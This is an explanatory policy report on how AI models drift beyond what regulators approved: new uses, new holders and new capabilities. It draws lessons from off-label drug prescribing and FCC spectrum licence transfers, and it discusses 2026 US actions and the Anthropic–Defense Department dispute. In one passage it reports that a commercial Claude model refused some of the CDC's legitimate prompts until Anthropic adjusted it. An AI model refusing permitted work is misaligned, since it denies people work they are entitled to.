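# Scope drift after approval in AI model authorization schemes

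## What an AI approval covers and how a model can outgrow it

An AI authorization scheme requires a developer to get an official decision before it may lawfully develop, release or use an AI model. Laws call that decision an approval, a permit or a licence. It is based on a review of one model at one time, but models seldom stay the same after review. Developers retrain them and connect them to new software, customers use them for purposes not described in the application, and companies change owners. Scope drift is any such change in use, holder or capability that departs from what the authority approved without a new decision.

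Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case for considering licences for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. They pointed to air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where firms already need permission to operate, and thought licensing was warranted only for the riskiest AI activities. They focused mostly on what a developer should show before release. After release, they suggested a light repeat of the risk assessment, perhaps every three months, and another before any "large" update. They acknowledged in a footnote that "large" still needed a more precise definition, and much of the difficulty of scope drift lies in defining it.

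### Approval, registration, disclosure and suspension

Registration requires a developer to tell the government that a model or training run exists. Officials then know whom to call and what to inspect, but they have no power to refuse the model or run. Disclosure requires the developer to publish or file information about its safety practices. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. After a model's release, officials can use a disclosure law to check the developer's conduct against its paperwork and act on a missing or false report, but the law gives them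 no grounds to withdraw a model whose paperwork is in order.

The powers that come with a filing matter more than its name. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to "register", but it also imposes handling rules, security risk assessments and inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as an example of approval at the development stage, which seems right.

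Approval reverses the default, so the developer may not go ahead if the authority does nothing. It also gives the authority continuing power over the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a deployment licence that the developer keeps only while it can show that it meets the safety standards, and they note that financial supervisors can commonly revoke licences. An authority can also attach conditions and require a new application when something changes. All of this requires a record of what the authority originally approved.

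An emergency suspension needs no prior approval. The government orders a developer to withdraw a model, or to cut off some of its users, because of a newly discovered danger. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline days after unveiling them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later officials let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The newsletter Transformer objected in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the government had acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. A suspension can stop a model quickly, but the lack of a baseline is a serious defect for controlling drift. Without one, the developer cannot tell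 which change would fix the problem, and officials cannot easily show that a later version has brought it back.

Dedicated shutdown powers have had a mixed reception. CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all omit the full-shutdown requirement in California's vetoed S.B. 1047. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a July 2026 bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The office of Rep. Lieu, a sponsor, argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had had to resort to using an export law "awkwardly".

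As of early December 2026, no US statute requires a licence for a frontier model. A June executive order set up a voluntary review, and the legal forum Just Security argued that the president would have needed authority from Congress to make it mandatory. Critics still call the resulting practice licensing, as in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Several bills are pending, including the new MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get a permit first.

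### Model M and the four objects of approval

Model M is a hypothetical model trained with 3×10^26 operations, three times the 10^26 threshold that US legislation often uses to define a frontier model. The authority approved it as a hosted coding assistant. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay on those servers. The approval allows M to access the network only under human supervision.

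An AI approval can attach to the developer, a model version, a deployed system or a use. Anderljung and colleagues note only that a government could license "either the activity or the entity", but the finer division helps in tracking later changes.

A developer licence works much like a banking licence. The authority examines whether the organisation can protect model weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents, and assesses risks before starting a training run. The licence remains valid through any number of model updates, which makes it attractive. But because it applies only to the developer, it does not limit what M may become or cover the customers who build products on M.

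An approval of a model version applies to the exact weights that the evaluators tested. An inspector can easily verify a match by comparing two files, but the approval soon goes out of date, because fine-tuning (further training that changes an existing model's weights) produces a different file. If an approval of "Model M" is read strictly, it lapses with the first bug fix that changes the weights. Under a looser reading, "Model M" is a brand name, and the approval extends to whatever the developer sells under it. Either way, the approval doesn't account for changes made around the weights, such as a new tool.

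The deployed system consists of the weights together with their safeguards, terms of access and scaffolding, which is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions. Customers use this whole system, so Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers to have the system-level features that users would get. An approval of the system does not cover what the developer does with the same weights elsewhere, including in its own offices. They recommend considering development licences partly for this reason, because companies use models internally before releasing them, some models never go on general sale, and a thief can take the weights at any stage.

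Approval of a use permits M to help with coding and nothing else. This is sensible because the same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. For models with both dangerous and safe uses, Anderljung and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, restricting fine-tuning and prohibiting certain applications. But a use is hard to observe. When a customer asks a coding assistant about drug doses, the software does not change, and the only trace is in the request logs. The model also keeps every ability that the approved use does not require.

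Because each object of approval leaves so much out, a workable scheme probably has to record several together. The approved baseline is the written record of the model version, safeguards, tools, access, uses and holder that the authority accepted.

### New use, new holder, new capability

Suppose two years pass and M's position changes a good deal, although the developer has not flagrantly broken any rules. M's training compute has barely increased from the 3×10^26 operations that brought it under the scheme, since fine-tuning usually adds little.

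| What happens to Model M | What the baseline records | Form of drift |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital adopts it to summarise patient records and suggest doses | Declared use: coding | New use |
| An investor buys the company that owns it | Holder: the company, under its previous owner | New holder |
| The developer updates it five times | Version: the weights that reviewers tested | New capability, if the updates add any |
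| The developer gives it new tools, including a browser that runs overnight | Tools: none that reach the network unsupervised | New capability, and a broken condition |

A declared use is a purpose that the applicant states in its application and that the review is based on. Drift into a new use is the form of drift that general-purpose models are most prone to, because developers offer them on platforms open to every sector and other firms build them into products. In the hospital, nobody has modified M, but the reviewers never measured how often it gets a dose wrong. M also becomes harder to stop once a ward depends on it, because switching it off then carries a medical risk that did not exist when the authority granted the approval. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to roll a model back at short notice, and they add that developers should generally avoid uses in which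 a sudden rollback would itself be dangerous.

A sale may leave a model's weights unchanged, but the new owner may differ in its security staff, its other interests and its willingness to keep the previous owner's promises. Models also change hands through leaks, which a rule about mergers would not prevent. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms.

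A model can gain capabilities through fine-tuning, better prompting or scaffolding, and the last two do not change its weights. A borderline case arises when many users discover an ability that the model always had but the reviewers missed. Strictly, the model has not changed and the baseline was wrong from the start. It still makes sense to treat the discovery as drift, because there is the same decision to make about a model that can do more than the authority believed when approving it.

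None of this implies misconduct. An update may make M safer, and the hospital may be better off with it. Even an unchanged model can become less risky as defences improve, since Anderljung and colleagues count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk of harm over what people could do without the model. The objection to drift is that nobody with authority has reviewed the change.

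An applicant can avoid much of the trouble by getting a vague baseline at the outset. One way is licence shopping, which means choosing the regulator, jurisdiction or reviewer that one expects to be most lenient. The usual danger is that an unsafe model gets through, but a lenient reviewer may also accept a vague baseline, and officials measure every later change against it. If the reviewer accepts "software and related professional work" as M's declared use, the hospital's purchase arguably falls within it, and no drift has occurred on paper. Anderljung and colleagues worry about a related problem, "regulatory flight", in which companies move to places with lighter rules. They propose applying a country's rules to any model that people there can use, so that moving abroad gains the company little. This seems sound, but it does not help when an applicant can choose between two reviewers in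 the same country.

### Seven questions for any scheme

Model M's two years suggest what to ask of a law or a proposal.

1. Is the baseline written down? If the file contains a name and a date, nobody can prove that M has changed. Publication matters as well. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, which leaves outsiders unable to check a developer against it.

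2. Who decides that a change is large enough? The developer knows most about its own update and has the strongest reason to call it minor. A regulator has less reason to do so, and usually less knowledge. The repeat assessments that Anderljung and colleagues recommend are a practice for developers, so under that arrangement the developer makes the first call.

3. Must the holder wait for an answer? If it only has to give notice, customers may have the new version before anyone has read the file. If it has to wait, so does the patch for a security hole.

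4. Do small changes add up? Say the rules demand a new review whenever an update raises M's score on a hacking test by more than 5 points. Five updates of 4 points each put M 20 points above the version that the reviewers saw, and if the developer compares each update with the one before, none of them triggers anything. Measured from the baseline, the second update would already be over the line, at 8.

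5. What happens on a sale? An investor who buys the company's shares leaves the name on the approval unchanged. A rival that buys only the weights takes M to an organisation the authority may never have examined. A scheme that deals with one of these transactions can easily miss the other.

6. Can the applicant choose its reviewer? The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that do the assessing in place of the government, Hashim and colleagues report. Frontier developers also have until the end of December 2026 to hire external safety auditors under a nonbinding accord with the White House, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that hires its own auditor will normally pick it, too, unless a rule prevents that.

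7. Who can detect and stop an unapproved change? Hosting helps in M's case, because one company runs the servers, keeps the logs and can restore an earlier version. The regulator sees none of this without audits, incident reports or employees willing to talk. Had the developer released the weights, it could not recall the copies either.

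## New uses after approval and the lesson of off-label drugs

A hospital's use of Model M, the hypothetical coding assistant, to suggest doses resembles off-label prescribing, which doctors do every day. In the United States, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never assessed it for. US law restricts the manufacturer rather than the doctor, and the practice has gone on long enough for researchers to measure some of the results.

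### How a drug gets its approved uses

The manufacturer chooses a drug's indications, meaning the conditions and patient groups it wants to sell the drug for. It runs clinical trials for them and sends the FDA the results with a proposed label. Since 1962 it has had to present substantial evidence that the drug works for the uses on the label, as well as showing that it is safe. Safety also depends on the indication, since a side effect that cancer patients would tolerate could rule out a headache pill. If the FDA is satisfied, it approves the drug and a label listing the indications, doses and warnings. The label is in effect a published baseline that includes the declared uses.

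After the FDA approves a drug, it has little say over how doctors prescribe it. State boards license doctors, and Congress has left the practice of medicine mostly to the states. A doctor can prescribe amitriptyline, an old antidepressant, for nerve pain without notifying anyone. The doctor still risks a malpractice suit if the treatment goes badly, and an insurer may refuse to pay.

Manufacturers have less freedom than doctors. No federal statute explicitly bans off-label promotion, so prosecutors rely on the rule that a drug's label must give adequate directions for every use the seller intends. If sales representatives promote an antidepressant for weight loss, weight loss becomes an intended use, the label has no directions for it, and the drug counts as misbranded. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime. But in a 2021 rule, the FDA clarified that it would not infer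 intent solely from a company's knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug off-label. A company can therefore earn money from such prescriptions for decades, provided it does not encourage them.

To promote a new use lawfully, the company must file a supplemental application asking the FDA to add the indication to the label, supported by clinical evidence for that use. In HealthDay's *'Off-Label' Prescription Drug Use Common*, a commentator named Fendrick said this requires two randomized, controlled trials and added, "It's expensive to get a claim." Since 1997 the law has also let the FDA accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, but even one trial can cost more than the new indication would earn. The company has even less incentive once cheap generics are on sale, because doctors will prescribe them for the new use too.

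The FDA can restrict the distribution of some dangerous drugs. Under a 2007 law, it can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety programme that the manufacturer must run to sell the drug. In the strictest programmes, only certified prescribers and pharmacies can take part, and the pharmacy may not dispense the drug until someone has documented a safety step, such as a negative pregnancy test.

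Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, so US pharmacies have dispensed it under restrictions of this kind since 1998, when the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy. Doctors soon prescribed it mainly for cancer, though the FDA didn't add multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, to the label until 2006. The restrictions were aimed at preventing exposure during pregnancy and left doctors free to discover the drug's most valuable use. It would be easier for an AI regulator to adopt restrictions aimed at a specific danger than a list of approved uses.

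### How common off-label use is, and how risky

About a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were off-label in 2001. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a nationally representative survey to match 160 commonly prescribed drugs with the diagnoses for which doctors prescribed them. They sorted the pairings into FDA-approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with limited or no support. Of an estimated 725 million prescriptions, 150 million were off-label, HealthDay reported, and 73% of those (109 million, or 15% of the total) had little or no evidence behind them. Psychiatric drugs had the least support, with strong evidence for only 4% of their off-label use.

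These figures are 25 years old, so the exact share has probably changed. They count prescriptions rather than injuries, and they exclude hospital prescribing.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) tracked adverse events among 46,021 patients at primary care clinics in Quebec who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2010. Doctors recorded the reason for each prescription electronically, so the researchers did not have to guess it. Off-label prescriptions made up 11.8% of the total, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Patients suffered 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months on off-label drugs, compared with 12.5 on drugs used as labelled.

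The raw rate was thus 58% higher for off-label use. The gap narrowed to 44% after the researchers adjusted for other differences, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *Off-label drug use increases adverse reaction risk*. The raw difference is about one extra event for every 116 years of treatment, which is small for one patient but adds up to many events across a health system. Eguale and colleagues also found that off-label uses without strong evidence carried a 54% higher risk than labelled use, while well-supported off-label uses carried about the same risk.

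Doctors did not assign patients to off-label drugs at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the patients. Dreischulte, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, thought people on off-label drugs were probably more vulnerable to begin with, which may be why the trials had excluded them. The split by evidence makes it less likely that vulnerability explains the whole gap, but doesn't rule it out, since doctors may try unsupported uses on the sickest patients after other treatments have failed.

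### Freedom to prescribe and its price

A drug's label lists only uses that a company chose to apply for, so it can lag well behind what doctors know. Doctors published promising results for thalidomide in myeloma in 1999, seven years before that use was added to the label. A ban on off-label use would have made patients with a fatal cancer wait for the label to change. For an old generic drug, the wait might never end, because even if university researchers produce excellent evidence for a new use, no company may want to pay for the application.

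Some patients have no labelled treatment option. RheumNow's *More Adverse Events with Off-Label Drug Use* (2015) noted that off-label prescribing is especially common in children, cancer, arthritis and uncommon conditions, because there may be too little research or too little profit in seeking approval. Trials often exclude children and pregnant women, and a rare disease may not have enough patients for a conventional trial. Forbidding unreviewed uses would leave many of these patients with no drug. When a doctor prescribes off-label, the doctor knows the patient's history, can stop the treatment and is accountable for the result.

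But roughly three-quarters or more of off-label prescribing in both the American and the Quebec data lacked strong evidence. Freedom to prescribe also reduces the incentive to get that evidence. A company that already sells a drug widely for an unapproved use can lose those sales if a trial fails, and gains only the right to advertise if it succeeds. Patients rarely know that a prescription is off-label, so they can't press for better evidence either. The Pharmaceutical Journal suggested that no drug treatment would have been the better choice for some of them.

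On this evidence, it would be a mistake either to ban off-label use generally or to ignore it. Recording what each drug is prescribed for is the more promising remedy. McGill reported that Tamblyn, a member of the Quebec team, wanted future health records to include treatment indications and outcomes so that researchers could monitor both labelled and off-label uses. An AI developer with request logs is much closer to being able to monitor uses than a pharmacist, who cannot do so from a drug's name and dose alone.

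### Penalties for promoting unapproved uses

Manufacturers that promote unapproved uses can face very large settlements. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle criminal and civil claims. A subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony over Bextra, a painkiller it had promoted for uses and doses the FDA had declined to approve on safety grounds. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion and pleaded guilty to charges that included promoting two antidepressants for unapproved uses: Paxil for patients under 18 and Wellbutrin for weight loss. The $3 billion also covered a failure to report safety data on a diabetes drug and disputes over pricing, so only part of it was for off-label promotion.

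Both cases came after the promotion had ended. Prosecutors dated the Paxil promotion from 1998 to 2003, and the settlement came about nine years later. Bextra had already left the market in 2005. Former employees supplied much of the evidence, because sales pitches in doctors' offices leave little record. A fine imposed a decade later may deter other companies, but it doesn't help patients who have already taken the drug.

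The First Amendment limits enforcement further. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a tightly controlled narcolepsy drug. A doctor working with the government recorded him promoting it for other conditions, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to misbrand it. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction 2–1. The majority held that the government could not prosecute a manufacturer or its representatives simply for truthful speech promoting a lawful off-label use. The ruling makes a case based only on accurate promotion much harder to win, but it binds only federal courts in three states, and prosecutors can still pursue false or misleading claims or use speech as evidence of intent.

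The FDA has since made more room for scientific communication. Its guidance, finalized in January 2025, describes how companies may send doctors information about unapproved uses without the FDA treating this alone as proof of a new intended use. The information should rest on scientifically sound studies, state plainly that the FDA has not approved the use, and include what doctors need to judge the evidence's weaknesses. Companies should keep it separate from advertising and avoid persuasive marketing techniques. The guidance is not binding, but it gives companies a fairly safe way to inform doctors, while promoting unapproved uses remains risky.

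### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug has a handful of indications, and each names a disease that doctors can diagnose. M's developer can write "coding" on its application, but customers will also ask M for letters, tax advice and laboratory protocols, and many requests mix several purposes. M also has no equivalent of the prescriber, who stands between the drug company and the patient, has years of training and can lose their licence. Anyone with a payment card may be able to send M a request.

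New uses of AI can also harm more bystanders than off-label prescriptions usually do. A bad prescription mostly hurts the patient who took it, although antibiotics are an exception because overuse breeds resistance. A single user who gets M to write malicious software can hurt thousands of people who never agreed to the risk. Individual benefit is a strong argument for giving an off-label drug to a child with a rare disease, but it is weaker when strangers bear the danger. These differences suggest that AI needs tighter control over some new uses than drugs do.

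Hosting makes that control more practical, because M's developer can refuse a request or close an account, whereas a drug company cannot track a pill once it leaves the warehouse. The developer could run something like the thalidomide programme at modest cost, for example by reserving help with network attacks for verified security teams while leaving everything else open. This would reduce customers' privacy, since a person or an automated system has to examine what they write. A developer that has released the weights has less control than the drug company, which can still limit the supply of pills.

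The FDA's lenient rule on knowledge is also a poor model for AI because developers have request logs. It is reasonable not to blame a drug company for prescriptions it had no part in. But a developer that can see from its logs that a tenth of M's traffic is turning into questions about doses is supplying each of those answers itself. The authority could reasonably require the developer to report the shift and either test M for the new use or restrict it.

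The rule on promotion applies only partly to AI models. If the developer advertises M to hospitals, the authority should treat medicine as a declared use and ask for evidence. But users find new purposes for a general-purpose model even when no one promotes them, so such a rule would miss most of the drift. It could also conflict with *Caronia*. The majority in that case relied on the fact that off-label prescribing was legal, which made a ban on truthful talk about it hard to justify. A rule that restricts the risky use rather than the advertising would probably be easier to defend in court.

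### Can approval by declared use work for a general-purpose model?

There is a serious argument that it cannot, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Approval by declared use covers only the uses that reviewers have assessed, so somebody has to list them in advance.
2. Nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance. A narrow list makes most ordinary use a breach, and a broad one excludes almost nothing.
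3. Good results in one use are weak evidence about another. M's coding scores reveal little about its dosing.
4. A request often looks the same whether its purpose is declared or not. A defender and a burglar may both ask M to find the weak points in a network.
5. Without a gatekeeper such as a prescriber, users will go beyond the declared uses whenever it suits them.

If all of this holds, people will either ignore the approval or stretch it to cover everything.

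The claim that nobody can list the uses in advance is hard to dispute, but legislators could list the prohibited uses instead. They don't have to foresee every good use of M to forbid its use in building a biological weapon, and a short list is easier to write and to train a model on. The Center for American Progress has urged Congress to prohibit the most harmful uses of AI. Such a list works for misuse but does nothing about good uses that are poorly tested. Dose suggestions wouldn't be on the list, for example, yet a wrong one could kill a patient. A list also doesn't help the developer tell a defender from an attacker.

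Access tiers help with that problem because the developer checks who is asking when the request itself reveals too little. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and shared their identities with officials. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Tiers can also widen access for users such as public-health laboratories, which have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude model refused some of its prompts, according to a later court order, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

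But whoever draws up the tiers has a good deal of power. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that secretly counts one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other party's. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk, though they would not stop a dishonest employee of a trusted organisation.

In the hospital case, the better answer is to approve the deployed system. A dosing tool built on M has a short list of uses, which M itself lacks. The tool's maker can name the patients, drugs and doctors it is for, and a health regulator can compare its errors with those of current practice. This answers the objection that coding results don't carry over, because someone tests the tool for the job it will do. It also restores the role of the prescriber, who can overrule a bad suggestion. Under a related rule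 in the EU's AI Act, a firm that changes a system's purpose can take on the duties of its provider.

Sector approval also has a gap. A doctor can skip the approved tool and type the question into an ordinary chat window, and then there is no medical product for anyone to submit for approval. The hospital can forbid this, and the developer can make M decline to calculate individual doses outside approved tools, though that would also turn away people with harmless questions. Some unapproved use seems unavoidable, and drug regulators tolerate a great deal of it.

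The argument succeeds against a scheme that approves M only for a list of permitted uses. A published list of declared uses is still useful, because customers can learn from it what reviewers tested, as they can from a drug label, and officials can compare it with the logs. A sensible scheme would allow most undeclared uses by default, prohibit a few, reserve some abilities for verified users, and require separate approval for systems that people rely on in medicine and similar fields. The developer would have to report any large undeclared use in its traffic. The threshold for "large" is a matter of judgement, but one that officials can adjust is better than a list of permitted uses that people would breach almost immediately.

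### When the customer rejects the limits

All these replies assume that someone can enforce a use limit. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department shows how hard that is when the limit exists only in a contract and the customer is powerful.

Anthropic had about as much control over how the department used Claude as a drug company has over how its pills are used. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security users. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those limits and no direct view of how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary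 Judgment* (2026). Safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov's monitoring only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's refusal to recommend a drug for an untested use. The surveillance argument has no real counterpart on a drug label, because it concerns what the state should be allowed to do even if the model works perfectly.

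After Anthropic refused a final demand in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had his department designate the company a supply chain risk. The department argued that a military supplier might interfere with operations it disliked. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leadership had told the department it would have to call in real time for an exception to a red line. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more generally that a company creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical product. That concern is fair, because a commander can't pause an operation to negotiate terms of service.

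Two courts reached opposite results under two different statutes. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not at open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but stressed that the department could choose another vendor. It also mattered that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model and that the department tested each new model before using it.

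In September a divided federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court applied the law to Anthropic even though the company has no remote off switch, because it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the department can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" a design change that would stop Claude from performing national-security functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg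 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as requiring deliberate subversion or deceit, and so as not covering a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court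 will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Developers can restrict how their models are used, which is AI's main advantage over drugs in controlling drift. If the majority's reasoning survives, that ability can count against a developer selling to the US government. The reasoning concerns what the government buys, so it would not prevent Congress from limiting uses by law. A customer would also find a statutory limit much harder to negotiate away. The department asked for all *lawful* uses, which would exclude any use Congress had prohibited, whatever the two sides had agreed.

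## Transfer of an approval and the lesson of spectrum licences

A limit on use binds whoever holds the approval, so it can fail when the approval passes to a company that the authority never examined. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has dealt with this problem for decades in licensing radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data. Companies trade these licences for billions of dollars, and the FCC has to decide whether each new holder is acceptable.

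### What a spectrum licence grants

A typical mobile licence gives one company the exclusive right to transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area for a fixed term. The right is exclusive because two networks using the same frequencies in the same place would interfere with each other. The company does not own the frequencies. The U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020) provides for the "use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof" under a licence.

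The FCC ties each licence to a named holder because much of its review concerns the applicant. The U.S. Code requires applicants to describe their citizenship, character, finances and technical ability, along with the station's frequencies, power and purposes. Foreign governments cannot hold a station licence, and the law limits foreign ownership of some other holders, such as broadcasters. If holders could sell their licences freely, a company that failed these checks could buy one from a company that had passed.

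### Prior consent and the test of control

Section 310(d) of the Communications Act prevents this by barring the transfer of a licence, or any rights under it, until the FCC finds that the transfer will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The rule covers both the sale of a licence (an assignment) and the purchase of the company that holds it (a transfer of control). It also covers involuntary transfers, such as those in a bankruptcy.

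The FCC assesses the buyer as if it were applying for a new licence, and is not allowed to consider whether another buyer would serve the public better. This makes it harder for officials to steer a licence towards a buyer they favour. But the public-interest test is broad, and the FCC can attach conditions that have little to do with radio signals.

A buyer can gain control without a majority of the votes. Since its 1963 Intermountain Microwave decision, the FCC has looked at who has use of the station's equipment, runs the station from day to day, sets policy, hires and fires staff, pays the bills and receives the profits. Someone who does most of these things may control the licence even if another company's name is on it.

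### Who answers for a leased licence

This test made it difficult for a company with idle frequencies to lease them to another firm that wanted to build a network, because the licence holder had to keep close control of the equipment. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) adopted a looser test for leases, based on the licence holder's control over how the tenant uses the spectrum, and created two kinds of lease.

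In a spectrum manager lease, the holder keeps control of the leased frequencies and only has to notify the FCC. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and Authority*, the holder must know enough about the tenant's activities to ensure compliance, be able to inspect them, and keep the right to end the lease. It is primarily responsible for the tenant's breaches, although the FCC can pursue the tenant as well.

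In a de facto transfer lease, the tenant takes control, so the parties need the FCC's consent first. The tenant has primary responsibility for breaches. The original holder still answers for its own violations, and for ongoing or egregious misconduct by the tenant that the holder knew or should have known about. For leases longer than a year, the FCC approves simple applications by the next business day and normally has 21 days to decide the rest, though it can open a further review of 90 days or more.

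This arrangement works well for the regulator. A licence holder that wants the lighter procedure has to keep supervising its lessee, and one that wants to hand over responsibility has to let the FCC vet the lessee first. Under either lease, the lessee is still bound by the restrictions on the licence's use.

### Build-out deadlines and repayment of discounts

Congress told the FCC to prevent companies from hoarding spectrum. Many licences therefore carry build-out deadlines, by which the holder must, for example, offer service to a given share of the local population. The network of a company that leases the spectrum can count towards the target, but the licence holder remains legally responsible for meeting it.

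The FCC also gives small companies discounts, called bidding credits, in its auctions. Without further rules, a small company could buy a licence at a discount and quickly resell it to a large carrier. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assignment or transfer of control* therefore requires a seller to repay the whole credit, with interest, if it sells to an ineligible buyer in the first two years. The share falls to 75% in year three, 50% in year four, 25% in year five and zero after that. A company that received a $100 million credit and sold to an ineligible large carrier in year four would owe $50 million plus interest.

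### NextWave, DISH and EchoStar

In 1996 NextWave won licences with bids of about $4.7 billion in an auction reserved for smaller companies. It agreed to pay in instalments, then went bankrupt. In January 2000 the FCC decided that the licences had been cancelled automatically in 1998, and at the end of 2000 it auctioned them again for about $16 billion, according to eWeek's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*. But the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in 2003 that the FCC could not revoke them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*. Bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company has not paid a debt that the bankruptcy could discharge. NextWave kept the licences and later sold many of them to large carriers.

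The ruling concerned unpaid money, so it would not stop an AI authority from revoking an approval over a safety breach. But an authority should not rely on payment conditions to control a model, because bankruptcy law may override them just when the model is about to be transferred.

DISH, a satellite television company, tested the rules on control in an auction that ended in 2015. Two newly formed companies, Northstar and SNR, placed winning bids totalling $13.3 billion and claimed about $3.3 billion in credits meant for businesses with average revenues of $15 million or less. DISH, whose revenues exceeded $13 billion a year, had an 85% stake in each company and financed about 98% of their winning bids, as Judge Millett recounted in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022).

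The two companies described DISH's stakes as non-controlling, but their contracts put DISH in charge of building and running their networks, and neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission. Each also had a single 30-day window to sell itself to DISH about five years after getting its licences, which is around when the duty to repay the credits runs out. A company that declined to sell would soon owe billions of dollars it had no way to pay.

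The FCC found in 2015 that DISH controlled both companies, and refused the credits. The companies paid full price for some licences and defaulted on 197 others, according to Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC's ruling*. A federal appeals court upheld the finding of control in 2017, but ordered the FCC to give the companies a chance to fix their contracts. They did revise them, but the FCC decided that DISH was still in control, and the court agreed in 2022. A test based on voting rights alone would probably have missed the arrangement, though the dispute took seven years.

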